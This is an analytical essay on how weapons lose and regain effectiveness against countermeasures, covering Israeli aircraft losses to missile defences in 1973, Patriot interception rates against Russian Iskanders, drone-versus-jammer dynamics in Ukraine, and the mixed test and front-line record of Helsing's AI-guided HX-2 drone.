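Egypt had nearly three times as many guns in 1973 as in 1967 and more than six times as many missile launchers. Yet Israel's loss rate on the Egyptian front was less than half its rate for the whole of the 1967 war, when it lost 46 aircraft. The CIA called Egypt's performance "dismal" by this measure. Even on 7 October, its worst day over Egypt, Israel lost 2.9 aircraft per 100 sorties, compared with 3.9 on the first day of the 1967 war.

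Some versions of the comparison overstate the fall in losses. Meyer quotes a drop from four aircraft lost per 100 sorties in 1967 to one in 1973, but the first figure seems to be for the first day of the 1967 war and the second an average for the whole of 1973.

A low loss rate is also a poor measure of failure when the attacker can choose to stay away. The CIA argued that air defences exist to protect troops, and that shooting down aircraft is only one way to do it. Above 10,000 feet, Israeli pilots were out of reach of most guns, could counter the SA-2 and SA-3 with jamming and tactics, and had time to dodge an SA-6 after seeing its launch. But bombing from that height while dodging missiles was inaccurate. The Israelis almost entirely gave up napalm and strafing, which require long, low approaches. Egyptian convoys crowding the roads to the canal crossings often escaped attack, and the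 bridges kept working.

The CIA admitted that it had little direct evidence of the damage the defences prevented. It relied partly on photographs, which seldom showed the lines of burnt vehicles seen in 1967, but that could be because the Egyptians of 1973 were spread out in defensive positions instead of retreating along roads. The fighting west of the canal provides clearer evidence, because the Israeli air force gave its army excellent support there after Israeli troops had overrun many missile sites.

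The CIA found no sign that electronic warfare had a major effect on the war's outcome, but in the same study it credited jamming with helping Israeli aircraft survive above 10,000 feet. Air defence was easier against aircraft that didn't jam. Israel's own Hawk missiles shot down 22 aircraft in 32 engagements, or 69%, which the CIA partly attributed to the attackers' lack of jamming and poor tactics.

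Israel's aircraft loss rate was about three times as high over Syria as over Egypt. The CIA thought the main reason was that Syrian tanks threatened Israel itself, so the Israeli air force had to accept more risk. The agency ruled out differences in equipment because Egypt and Syria used the same types. But Syria had 15 SA-6 battalions to protect about 1,800 square nautical miles of battlefield, while Egypt had ten for 3,700. If most of the Syrian SA-6s were near the front, they were up to three times as dense as Egypt's, which may explain part of the difference in loss rates.

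### How the air force recovered

Israeli aircraft losses on the Egyptian front fell before American help arrived. Israel lost 32 aircraft there in the first four days. On 10 October it stopped attacking the bridges, and in the next four days it lost at most six. The first replacement aircraft did not arrive from the United States until about 14 October, and Israeli troops crossed the canal on the night of the 15th, so neither can explain this first drop. The most likely explanation is that pilots were spending less time where the defences were strongest.

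Other changes in tactics helped. Over the Golan, pilots approached low and fast through Jordanian airspace, climbed briefly to attack the Syrian tanks from the side, and turned away behind Mount Hermon. Helicopters jammed radars from outside missile range, dropped chaff and watched for launches. Watching for launches had limited value against the SA-6, which could reach an aircraft within seconds.

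These measures protected aircraft, but the air force could not support the army properly until it no longer had to fly within range of the missiles. On 14 October the Egyptians attacked beyond the range of their missile batteries, and Israeli tanks and aircraft destroyed more than 200 Egyptian tanks. Two days later Israeli tanks began raiding the missile sites west of the canal.

General Avraham Adan, a division commander, asked for air strikes on a fortified position but learned that nearby missiles made them impossible. His tanks then attacked the missile batteries. Egypt pulled other batteries back, and aircraft bombed the position the next day. Brant writes that ground troops opened a 15-mile-wide gap in the missile cover.

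Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Air Force* credits aircraft with destroying 32 Egyptian missile sites and damaging 11. The air force made its major raids inside the defended area from 14 October onwards, so tanks and aircraft were probably helping each other by then.

Israeli ground-attack aircraft therefore count as a weapon defeated by countermeasures, even though most of them survived. They had been highly effective in 1967, were much less so against the new defences, and became effective again where Israel removed the missiles. The surprise attack, the abandoned plan and the untrained crews made the failure worse but cannot explain all of it, because results improved with much the same aircraft and crews.

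On the Egyptian front, Israel suffered 80% of its losses in the first 54% of its strike sorties, and losses per strike sortie then fell by about 70%. Flying over Syria apparently became no safer after 13 October. By the end of that day, the air force had flown about 84% of its strike sorties on that front and suffered 84% of its losses there. This comparison is rough because Israel lost only eight aircraft over Syria in the later period.

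The size of the improvement late in the war is uncertain. According to Pentagon figures that Doyle cites, Israel lost four aircraft in 2,261 strike sorties over Sinai between 16 and 24 October. The CIA counted six losses in 263 strike sorties on 18 October alone, and none in 357 the next day.

American equipment probably helped sustain the recovery. The United States delivered 34 Phantoms between 14 and 21 October, along with more bombs and missiles. Israel fired 50 Mavericks, television-guided missiles that a pilot could launch from a distance, and 39 hit. It also fired 197 Shrikes at radars, more than the 145 it owned before the war. After the war, Peled still wanted a better anti-radar missile, and the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, told visiting American congressmen that Israel had "no good answer now to the SA-6".

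### Lebanon in 1982

Israel attacked Syrian missile batteries again in 1982, in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. This time the air force had prepared the attack, and it gained almost complete control of the air. Doyle considers the result much closer to 1967 than to 1973.

According to an Israeli participant's account in *Airpower in 20th Century*, the planners allowed a margin for error by doubling the number and power of the jammers and dropping twice as much chaff as their calculations called for. They also required two separate checks before counting a battery as destroyed, because smoke or a misleading camera angle could hide launchers that still worked. The participant says the jamming and chaff left the Syrian defences almost blind, and that the air force wanted to pass this test "after the trauma of Yom Kippur", as Israelis call the 1973 war.

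By 1982 Israel was familiar with the SA-6. It had captured Soviet air-defence equipment in 1973 and had nine years to prepare. It had also learned that cheap unmanned aircraft could draw fire. Meyer reports that one target drone attracted 32 missiles during the 1973 war and still returned.

Israel used several of these preparations together, so the victory does not show which mattered most. Israel also chose when to attack, and its aircraft did not have to rescue an outnumbered army at the same time.

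## How quickly opponents adapt and weapons are repaired

Israel had nine years after the 1973 war to prepare a way to counter the SA-6, while German night fighters recovered from Window, the British chaff, in about a month. A single success rate doesn't show how quickly opponents adapted, because it averages the period when a weapon worked with the period when it didn't.

### Three intervals

How useful a weapon is over a whole war depends heavily on three lengths of time:

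- countering time, from the weapon's first use to the opponent's first effective countermeasure;
- noticing time, from that countermeasure until the weapon's users realise that something is wrong;
- repair time, from then until a counter-countermeasure reaches the units that need it.

Suppose a war lasts 18 months and crews fire a weapon at a steady rate. Its kill probability per shot is 60% before the enemy finds a countermeasure and 10% afterwards. If countering takes six months, noticing two and repair ten, the average over the war is

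(6 × 60% + 12 × 10%) / 18 = 27%

If the repair takes five months instead of ten and fully restores the weapon, the average rises to 41%. Keeping the ten-month repair but making the original weapon perfect would raise it to only 40%.

Each month saved adds about 2.8 percentage points, whether the failure is noticed sooner or repaired sooner. In practice, noticing sooner probably helps more, because crews who know that a weapon has stopped working can switch to another, as Ukrainian gunners did when they stopped using Excalibur. Crews can also fire more of their shots early, but heavy use gives the opponent more to study, a risk TWZ raises about Patriot.

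The example assumes that the enemy does not respond to the repair. But Russia responded when improved guidance for the JDAM bomb arrived in May 2023, and the bomb's hit rate reached its lowest point two months later.

### Luttwak on success, Morse and Kimball on measurement

The strategist Edward Luttwak argues that success in war hastens its own end. A weapon that does great damage gives the enemy a strong reason to spend money and talent on defeating it, while a mediocre one may keep working because nobody bothers to counter it. Defense.info's *The Logic of War and Peace* (2020) summarises his book as arguing that, at the technical level, a new weapon gives an advantage only briefly before countermeasures appear, followed by counter-countermeasures. In *Strategy*, a talk about the book, Luttwak (2002) imagined an antitank weapon that no countermeasure could defeat. The result would be "no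 more tanks", so the weapon would soon have no targets.

The Styx missile supports the argument that a weapon's success prompts countermeasures. After it sank the *Eilat* in 1967, Israel hurried to buy the missile boats that defeated the Styx six years later. But the expectation of success can be enough, since the Allies had a noise-maker ready for the German T5 torpedo almost as soon as it began hitting ships. Iraq unintentionally made its Scuds harder for Patriot to intercept.

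Luttwak also doesn't specify how long a "short period" is. It could be three weeks or six years, so a weapon that still works, like the GBU-39 bombs that Ukraine dropped from aircraft, is never evidence against his argument. Warbird Forum's *The paradoxical logic of strategy* does quote him as saying that a course of action tends to turn into its opposite unless something else outweighs the logic of strategy. Facing an opponent too poor or too hard-pressed to respond would presumably be one such exception.

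Philip Morse and George Kimball, who analysed anti-submarine operations for the US Navy during the Second World War, were more interested in measuring the contest. Morse and Kimball (1951), in *Methods of operations research*, which first circulated in classified form just after the war, used a quantity called the operational sweep rate:

sweep rate = contacts × area searched / (submarines present × hours flown)

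An aircraft's sweep rate is the area it effectively searches in an hour. If the rate falls while the aircraft and crews stay the same, the enemy has probably found a countermeasure. In the Bay of Biscay, the rate fell after German submarines received equipment that detected Allied radar, and recovered once Allied aircraft had radar with a shorter wavelength. Tracking such a rate can help forces notice a countermeasure sooner, but only if someone can estimate how many submarines were there to find.

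Morse and Kimball also treated the choice of measures and countermeasures as a game in which neither side knows what the other will choose. Suppose an air force has radar-homing and heat-seeking missiles, and enemy aircraft can carry either chaff or flares. The kill probabilities per shot are as follows.

| | Enemy carries chaff | Enemy carries flares |
|---|---|---|
| Radar-homing missile | 20% | 80% |
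| Heat-seeking missile | 70% | 30% |

An air force that always fires radar-homing missiles will succeed 20% of the time once the enemy learns of it, and one that always fires heat-seekers will succeed 30% of the time. If crews choose at random, with a 40% chance of firing a radar-homing missile, they succeed 50% of the time whichever countermeasure the enemy carries. This is a good reason to keep both kinds of missile in service.

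The calculation requires both sides to know the options and the numbers in advance. Many of the worst surprises, such as the SA-6's new frequencies, were options nobody had listed. The calculation also does not show how long an organisation will take to act on a falling rate.

### The Iskander missile against Patriot

The Iskander-M is a Russian ballistic missile with an official range of 500 km. Russia also fires the Kinzhal (an air-launched version) and the similar North Korean KN-23. Patriot is the only system in Ukraine that can stop the Iskander, according to Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026). Patriot's software predicts where the missile will be, and the newer PAC-3 interceptor must hit the warhead directly.

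In May 2025 Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, said that modified Russian missiles were manoeuvring in flight and carrying radar decoys, which made their paths harder to predict. The US Defense Intelligence Agency later confirmed the problem. In its examples, Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles on 28 June and stopped seven of 13 on 9 July.

In October the *Financial Times* reported that the interception rate had risen to 37% in August and then fallen to 6% in September, as quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025). Missile Matters dates the 6% to October, apparently by mistake. The missiles reportedly followed a normal path and then dived steeply or manoeuvred just before impact.

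RUSI's *Iskander*, a 2025 commentary by Sam Cranny-Evans and Sidharth Kaushal, gives counts from a dataset compiled by a Ukrainian researcher.

| Period | Missiles launched | Intercepted | Rate per missile launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to 24 October 2025 | 939 | 227 | 24% |
| January 2025 to the start of summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September 2025 | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1 to 24 October 2025 | 78 | 14 | 18% |

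These counts don't fit the newspaper's figures. If the rate was only 6% in September, it must have been well above 37% earlier in the summer to average 37% over the four months, but the *Financial Times* reports that it rose to 37% in August. The two sources may have counted different missiles. Both show a fall in the autumn, but the fall is much smaller in the counts.

The rate was already low before the summer, and it more than doubled after Ihnat had described the modified missiles, so the modifications he described can't explain the whole pattern. Patriot's makers may have found a partial repair that Russia then overcame with a second change. More of the summer's missiles may also have happened to fly toward Patriot batteries.

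RUSI found that Ukraine usually stopped either most of the missiles in an attack or none. Of the 50 attacks between June and September, 36 had no interceptions, and six engagements accounted for 52 of the 67 missiles shot down. If the defenders had missed the 17 missiles they stopped in a single attack, the interception rate for those months would have fallen to 28%. A monthly rate can therefore change widely even when neither the missile nor Patriot has changed.

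RUSI weighed three explanations for the decline. One is a steeper trajectory. A missile that climbs higher comes down faster, which leaves the defenders less time and lets the missile turn harder, because the aerodynamic force available for turning depends on

½ × air density × speed²

Doubling the speed at a given height quadruples the force. Missile Matters suggests that a steeper dive would leave less room for sideways manoeuvres and would work mainly by cutting the time available for interception. It agrees that Russia could make the change with software alone. A steeper trajectory reduces range, so it is consistent with this explanation that many of the recent targets were within 200 km of Russian-held territory. The main objection is that the PAC-3 has hit much faster test targets. The older PAC-2 interceptors, which Ukraine also uses, may be easier to evade.

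The second possibility is better decoys. The Iskander can release six decoys from the base of the missile, and new software might let them deceive the PAC-3's radar. This would fit the reports of a software upgrade better than a steeper dive, which needs little new software, but RUSI found no concrete evidence that the decoys had improved.

RUSI thought the third explanation, that large mixed attacks overwhelmed the defenders, was unlikely. Ukraine had faced such attacks since the start of the war, and it seemed to do better against Iskanders when Russia fired more of them, though that may be because Russia sends its largest salvos at well-defended cities. The drone interception rate also rose from 84% to 87% in September 2025, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, so Ukraine's defences were not failing in general.

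Undefended targets and a shortage of interceptors may explain some of the decline. Crews probably fired one interceptor at each missile instead of two or three. Missile Matters puts the PAC-3's earlier success rate at 60 to 70% per shot. At 65%, firing one interceptor instead of two would cut the chance of stopping a missile from 88% to 65%, if the shots are independent. That drop is far too small to explain a 6% interception rate at defended targets.

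Patriot probably counts as a weapon weakened by countermeasures, since both the Ukrainian air force and American intelligence blamed Russian changes. How much those changes contributed is unknown, because Ukraine doesn't publish the number of interceptors it fires.

### What the results of 2026 add

The interception rate kept rising and falling in 2026. It was 17% in about May, according to Ракурс's *Украинская ПВО перехватила 90% дронов, но только 17% баллистических ракет*, and 40% in June, according to Радіо Свобода's *Міноборони*. From September to November, Ukraine stopped 26 of an estimated 331 missiles, or 8%, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). The launch estimate includes 83 hypersonic missiles, but the 26 interceptions seem to exclude Zircons, which are hypersonic. Ukraine stopped eight Zircons in September alone,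 according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026). Adding those eight interceptions raises the rate to 10%.

By then, a shortage of interceptors could explain almost all of the result. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was receiving about 12 Patriot missiles a month from the United States and needed to stop about 150 ballistic missiles (Taradiuk, 2026, *Ukraine receives 12 Patriot missiles per month from US, Zelensky says*). With no other supply, Ukraine would stop only 8% of them even if every interceptor hit.

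When the defenders had interceptors, they could still stop many ballistic missiles. They stopped 60% of those used in an attack on Kyiv on 24 September, according to Militarnyi's *Zelensky* (2026). One night is weak evidence, but it suggests that Russia had not made its missiles immune to Patriot.

Experts still disagreed about what Russia had changed. *Россия получила сигнатуры Patriot* (Купновицкая, 2026) quotes the reserve officer Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, who says engineers have upgraded Patriot many times during the war and Russia plans routes around the sector each radar covers. Other experts in the same article think the Iskander had most of its supposedly new abilities from the beginning. If they are right, Russia may have changed how it used the missile more than the missile itself.

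New hardware will take longer. In October 2026 the US Army agreed to put $660 million into a new interceptor, the PAC-3 Edge (*Hypersonic Missile Interceptors for Patriot*, Militarnyi, 2026). Of the five remedies in *Ukraine has five ways to stop Russia's Iskanders* (Axe, 2026), two will arrive in 2027 and one in 2029. Another is to find the launchers, which spend about twenty minutes in the open. Russia has already made that harder by introducing longer-range Iskanders (*Russia Is Now Using Longer-Range Iskander Ballistic Missiles*, Altman and Rogoway, 2026).

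### Drones and jammers in Ukraine

How drones and jammers in Ukraine overtake each other is well understood, but there are few good measurements of how quickly it happens. People often say it happens every few weeks.

A small attack drone normally depends on two radio links, one for the pilot's commands and one for the video it sends back. Jamming either link is enough to stop the drone, as a Ukrainian manufacturer explains in РБК-Україна's *Штучний інтелект та "автопілот"* (2026). Jammers often transmit at 50 watts or more, far more power than the drone or the pilot's transmitter uses.

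Changing frequency helps because it makes the jammer spread its power across many channels. Suppose a pilot transmits 1 watt from 5 km away. With similar aerials and a clear view, a 50-watt jammer on the same frequency will be stronger at the drone from up to 35 km away. If the jammer has to cover 50 channels, it has only 1 watt for each and must be closer to the drone than the pilot is. With 1,000 channels, its reach falls to about 1.1 km. But a drone attacking a vehicle that carries the jammer has to cross that last kilometre, so changing frequency alone cannot always protect the drone.

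Fibre-optic control replaces the radio links with a thin cable that the drone unwinds as it flies. The cable carries commands and video, but it limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Onboard guidance lets a drone steer itself over the last stretch after it loses contact with its pilot.

Russia used heavy jammers from the start of the full-scale invasion in February 2022. Small jammers for vehicles and trenches became widespread in late 2023, when the standard control frequency was losing its value, according to the same manufacturer. Russian units began using fibre-optic drones in 2024, and both sides used them widely in 2025. These approximate dates put about a year between the spread of small jammers and the use of drones they could not jam. Individual units may have changed frequencies within weeks, but the evidence is mostly from soldiers and manufacturers, who remember particular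 cases and sometimes have equipment to sell. Measuring how quickly each side adapts would require hit rates by frequency, place and date.

The figures for long-range drones are better. Ukraine's overall rate for shooting down drones and missiles fell in 2025, then rose from 80.2% in December to 90% in March 2026 (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). Ukraine's defence ministry credited new defences and improvements to older ones. Russia increasingly used jet-powered Shahed-238 drones, which fly at about 400 km/h and leave less time for interception.

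Ukraine shot down 1,935 of the jets in September 2026. *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports 2,688 for October. Interceptions of the slower drones rose faster, so the jets' share of the two groups fell from 42% to 38%, though October's count of slower drones explicitly includes decoys, which may account for some of the fall. The rise in jets shot down is therefore not enough to show a rapid shift to jets. These numbers count only interceptions, so they cannot show how many jets got through.

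### A timeline of the cases

The table shows when the turning points came for each weapon whose history can be dated at least roughly. The last column gives the section that covers each weapon.

| Weapon | First use | Effective countermeasure | Users notice | Repair in service | Section |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knickebein | August 1940 | autumn 1940 | autumn 1940 | none | German bombing beams |
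| Y-Gerät | October 1940 | early 1941 | by April 1941 | none | German bombing beams |
| German night-fighter radar | by December 1942 | 24 July 1943 | 24 July 1943 | August 1943 | Chaff, flares and torpedo decoys |
| T5 torpedo | September 1943 | September 1943 | spring 1944 | no date | Chaff, flares and torpedo decoys |
| Sparrow | April 1965 | by 1967 | by July 1968 | April 1969 | Air-to-air missiles over Vietnam |
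| SA-2 over North Vietnam | July 1965 | 1966 to January 1967 | no date | by December 1972 | Other guided missiles |
| Styx | 1967 | 6 October 1973 | by 10 October 1973 | none during the war | Chaff, flares and torpedo decoys |
| Israeli ground-attack aircraft | June 1967 | 6 October 1973 | 7 October 1973 | 16 October 1973 | Israeli aircraft in 1973 |
| Excalibur | 2022 | early 2023 | by August 2023 | none by 2026 | GPS-guided weapons in Ukraine |
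| JDAM in Ukraine | February 2023 | within weeks | by May 2023 | May 2023 | GPS-guided weapons in Ukraine |
| Patriot against Iskander | spring 2023 | 2024 or early 2025 | by May 2025 | none confirmed | above |

The dates when each force noticed a problem are the least reliable, since crews usually know before their commanders do. Air Force investigators were trying to explain Sparrow missile failures in 1966, two years before the Navy ordered the Ault review. German submarine crews probably took longest to notice because they mistook explosions for hits.

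Opponents took anywhere from almost no time to six years to counter a weapon, but the longest times include years of peace. Israel faced no further Styx attacks on its warships between 1967 and 1973, so it had six years to prepare and may have been ready much sooner.

Repair times depended heavily on what had to change. The night fighters changed tactics in about three weeks and the Israelis in nine days, and in August 1990 engineers changed Patriot's software to engage Iraq's Al-Hussein missiles in less than a week. Excalibur needs a new receiver and has gone more than three years without a fix. Topgun falls in between. It needed little new equipment, but its first class graduated nine months after Ault's review began, and training enough crews to affect results took longer.

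## AI-guided drones in tests and at the front

Jamming the radio link is the usual way to stop a small attack drone. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* mentions a briefing to the British Parliament that cited reports that Russian electronic warfare caused 75% of Ukraine's drone losses. Drones that can steer themselves, such as the HX-2 made by the Munich company Helsing, depend less on the link. Helsing says the HX-2 hit nearly every target in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya, but a Ukrainian document records five hits in 14 deployments at the front.

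### What the software does and what the crew does

The HX-2 is a catapult-launched drone that weighs about 12 kg, flies at about 220 km/h and has an official range of 100 km. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a crew of four near Pokrovsk who normally fly it toward a target that reconnaissance drones have found. Software can then take over up to three steps of the kill chain.

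| Function | What the software does | Countermeasure it removes | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midcourse guidance | works out the drone's position from what its camera sees | GPS jamming and spoofing | cloud, or ground without landmarks |
| Visual target acquisition | picks out likely targets in the image | some of the effect of a poor video link | camouflage, decoys, wrecks |
| Terminal guidance | follows the chosen target and steers into it | jamming of the pilot's link during the final approach | smoke, nets, gunfire |

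The crew still decides when and where to fly, and the pilot confirms the target the software proposes. After that, the drone continues on its own. The pilot, who uses the call sign Black, told DW that the system cannot yet tell an intact target from a destroyed one.

Terminal guidance helps even when nobody is jamming. Over flat ground, a radio link reaches roughly

distance in km = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

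where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two aerials in metres. With the crew's aerial 10 metres up, a drone 88 km away loses contact when it descends below about 330 metres. Unless another aircraft relays the signal, the pilot can't steer the final dive.

The farther a jammer reaches, the more the drone's software has to do alone. The HX-2 flies a kilometre in about 16 seconds, so terminal guidance is enough against a jammer that works only at short range. If jamming begins 35 km from the target, the drone has to fly for almost ten minutes without its pilot, so it must also navigate and find the target itself.

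Helsing (2024) launched the HX-2 as "resistant" to jamming, and company information quoted by Janes called it "immune to electronic warfare". Black said that it is vulnerable, like most drones. The need for a pilot to approve the target may explain the disagreement, because approval requires a working link. If a jammer cuts the link first, the drone must either give up or attack without approval. Janes took the company's claim to mean that the HX-2 could search for, identify and attack targets on its own. It would then no longer need the link, but there would be no pilot who might notice that the target is a wreck or a civilian lorry.

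### The trials of 2025

Helsing (2026) said in a January statement that the HX-2 had consistently scored "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in the three countries. The number of reported hits is small. The Jerusalem Post, citing the *Financial Times*, reports five in Germany and 17 in Kenya. But Molinelli (2025), in *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya*, counts only 15 launches there. Either one of the Kenyan numbers is wrong or they cover different flights.

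If the German result was five hits in five launches, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from 57% to 100%. For 15 out of 15, it runs from 80% to 100%. (Both intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples.) The Kenyan trial is also better evidence because Helsing's staff carried out only the first launch, and Scottish infantry soldiers did the rest in difficult terrain.

In December 2025 Germany's top soldier, Carsten Breuer, put the chance of destroying a target above 90% for both the HX-2 and the Virtus, a rival drone from Stark Defence, according to UNITED24 Media. The Virtus had failed twice in the German session where the HX-2 scored its five hits. One Virtus veered off course and its battery caught fire. Breuer's figure for the Virtus must either leave out that session or include many later successes. None of these scores comes with a measure of how strong the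 jamming was, if there was any.

### Five hits in fourteen

The first bad news from Ukraine came from Bloomberg in January 2026. It had seen a presentation, dated 20 November 2025, by a unit of the German defence ministry. Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026) gives the details. Only 25% of the HX-2s managed to launch in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, a drone unit, and three people blamed the catapult. The drones were supposed to have midcourse guidance, visual target acquisition and terminal guidance, but did not have all of them installed. (Kyiv Post describes the same presentation as saying that the components for all three were missing.)

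Bloomberg's sources also said that jamming near the front had cut the drones' links to their operators. Espreso attributes this to five people, but Kutielieva and Balachuk attribute it to three in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*.

Helsing said it did not know of the presentation, disputed the launch failures and denied that Ukraine was holding off on orders. It said that more than six Ukrainian units had asked for the HX-2 and that the unit that tested it wanted over 1,000 more. A spokeswoman for the German ministry said the ministry's management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation.

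The German newspaper *WELT* then reported the five hits in 14, citing a Ukrainian document sent to the German ministry. According to Militarnyi's account of the *WELT* report, most of the failures were unrelated to Russian air defences. The document attributed them to unstable video, limited target acquisition and rigid touch controls that forced pilots into risky manoeuvres. Defence24 adds that the fixed camera had no zoom, so crews had to fly dangerously close to identify a target and lost more drones before they could strike.

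The 25% launch rate and the five hits in 14 can't both describe the same attempts, because a quarter of 14 drones is three or four, too few for five hits. The 14 probably includes only drones that got into the air, or comes from a different set of tests. If it includes only drones that flew, and the same launch rate applied, the HX-2 hit its target in about 9% of attempts.

Helsing told POLITICO that Ukraine had used only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s at the front, too few for reliable conclusions, according to ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), a reprint of POLITICO's article. The sample is indeed too small to measure how good the drone was, since the 95% interval for five hits in 14 is 16% to 61%. But it is large enough to show that the drone was not performing as it had in the trials. If the true hit rate in those conditions had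 been 90%, a result this bad would have occurred about once in 800,000 tries.

Enemy action explains only part of this. Defence24's introduction attributes the 36% to Russian jamming, but WELT and POLITICO, which describe the causes in more detail, attribute most failures to the drone itself. The two causes can be hard to separate. A pilot whose picture breaks up may not know whether a jammer or a bad transmitter is responsible, and Russian soldiers may shoot down a drone that flew too close because it lacked a zoom. On this evidence, the early HX-2 resembles the Mark 14 torpedo, which failed mostly because of its own defects, more than it resembles Excalibur.

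If the drones had no terminal guidance, their failures are weak evidence of whether AI terminal guidance works under jamming.

### Fifteen hits in seventeen

The HX-2 did much better in spring 2026 at Project Flytrap, an American exercise at Pabradė in Lithuania. The count of 15 hits and two near misses from 17 drones comes from Axios's *U.S. troops test German-made Helsing attack drones in Europe* (2026). A Helsing representative confirmed Axios's information directly to Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania*. The Army's confirmation is second-hand, through Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Tests German HX-2 Drones Already Used by Ukraine*, which attributes the count to the US military, and Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*, which says the Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller,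 disclosed it.

The exercise ran from 27 April to 31 May and included about 200 drone flights. Its main purpose was to test defences against drones. In one phase, American soldiers faced British paratroopers in simulated engagements (Elliott, 2026, *Counter-drone crucible*).

Miller said soldiers had used the HX-2 for reconnaissance as well as strikes, because it could find and track targets with onboard computer vision and "fly even under jamming". WELT reported, according to InternetUA's summary, that the jammers resembled those Russia uses in Ukraine. The interference kept an American reconnaissance drone from working properly, so the soldiers used the HX-2 instead.

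The 95% interval for 15 out of 17 runs from 66% to 97%, which does not overlap with the interval for the Ukrainian result. A gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the true hit rates were equal. But almost everything differed between the two places:

- Helsing says it had substantially modernised the drone after its early use in Ukraine.
- Helsing's hardware and software engineers were at the exercise "in force", as Miller put it.
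- The organisers chose the jammers and where to put them, while a Russian unit can change both after each attack.
- The Ukrainian crews had to find real targets that were trying to stay hidden.

A better drone could explain the whole improvement, and so could easier conditions. The two scores can't separate these explanations.

### Results since spring 2026

Russian soldiers had noticed the HX-2 by early March 2026, when a Russian Telegram channel published pictures of its debris. That month DW's reporter joined the crew near Pokrovsk on a day chosen for its good weather. The motor failed to start, the drone had trouble connecting to the ground station, and it took off only on the second attempt. Then cloud moved in, the pilot struggled to navigate, and the crew gave up. The crew hit a truck on its next deployment, in better weather.

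Waiting for clear skies is sensible, but it raises the hit rate because a count of flights leaves out the days when nobody could fly. Missile statistics similarly leave out the MiGs that no American crew had a chance to shoot at.

Soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade estimated a much higher success rate. Draft IDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*, which summarises a video by the state-owned UNITED24 Media, reports their estimate that about 80% of the drones they launched hit their targets. They blamed the other 20% on faulty catapult launches and extreme signal loss. The estimate is given without counts, and the video comes from a government with good reasons to praise a weapon that Germany pays for. The mention of signal loss is more informative, since it suggests that jamming or distance could still defeat the drone, presumably before it locked onto a target.

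An industry source told Rozouvan in October that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions in the past year (Rozouvan, 2026, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*). The HX-2 does not use the Starlink satellite service, and some crews reportedly valued it for reaching targets near Donetsk, where Russian jamming of Starlink stopped other drones.

That is a big change from what Helsing told DW for an article published in July, when it said too few of the drones had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment. Both statements could be true if most of the missions came later. By now there should be enough missions to assess the drone. An 80% hit rate over 2,000 missions would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. Helsing did not answer when DW asked for the current rate in April.

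| Setting | Reported result | 95% interval | Jamming | Who supplied the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2025 | 5 hits | 57–100% if 5 launches | not reported | *Financial Times*, via The Jerusalem Post |
| Kenya, 2025 | 15 launches or 17 hits | 80–100% if 15 of 15 | not reported | Molinelli; *Financial Times* |
| Ukraine, first front-line tests | 5 of 14 | 16–61% | Russian | Ukrainian document, via WELT |
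| Lithuania, spring 2026 | 15 of 17 | 66–97% | strong, chosen by the organisers | Axios, confirmed by Helsing |
| Ukraine, 59th Brigade | about 80% | no counts | Russian | soldiers' estimate |
| Portugal, September–October 2026 | "100%" | no counts | satellite navigation blocked | Helsing, via Rozouvan |

The Portuguese trial lasted three weeks and included moving targets. A Helsing representative said that jamming blocked satellite navigation completely, all the way to the target. That is a demanding test of midcourse guidance, but it is different from cutting the pilot's link.

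Germany has not yet bought the HX-2 in quantity. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that the drone completed live-warhead trials at Meppen in mid-November, after the Virtus did in August. Parliament allows mass purchases only once a drone has passed its whole qualification, so the firm orders cover only the drones needed for qualification. According to Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026), Germany's procurement office still expects initial deliveries and training before the end of the year. Mukhina's *German army chief watches drones from Helsing company that supplies weapons* (2026) reports that the army chief also watched Helsing drones hit tanks at Lithuania's Rūdninkai range.

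### Whether onboard guidance raises hit rates under jamming

The best evidence so far is probably from Lithuania, where the HX-2 kept finding and hitting targets under jamming that disrupted an American drone. But the two drones had different designs and jobs, and there is no score for the American one. The comparison supports Helsing's claim that the HX-2 resists jamming better than some drones, but it doesn't show how much of that resistance comes from AI and how much from better radios.

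Results from the front are harder to interpret. Oleksandr Karpyuk, the senior sergeant of the unit near Pokrovsk, told DW that Helsing's earlier drone, the plywood HF-1, did badly at first but hit more than 50% of its targets in that area after the company improved it. His before-and-after comparison covers roughly the same part of the front, but Helsing may have changed several things at once, the crews gained experience, and Karpyuk gave no starting figure. The Bloomberg presentation was less favourable to the HF-1 and reported that about 40% of those delivered were still in storage.

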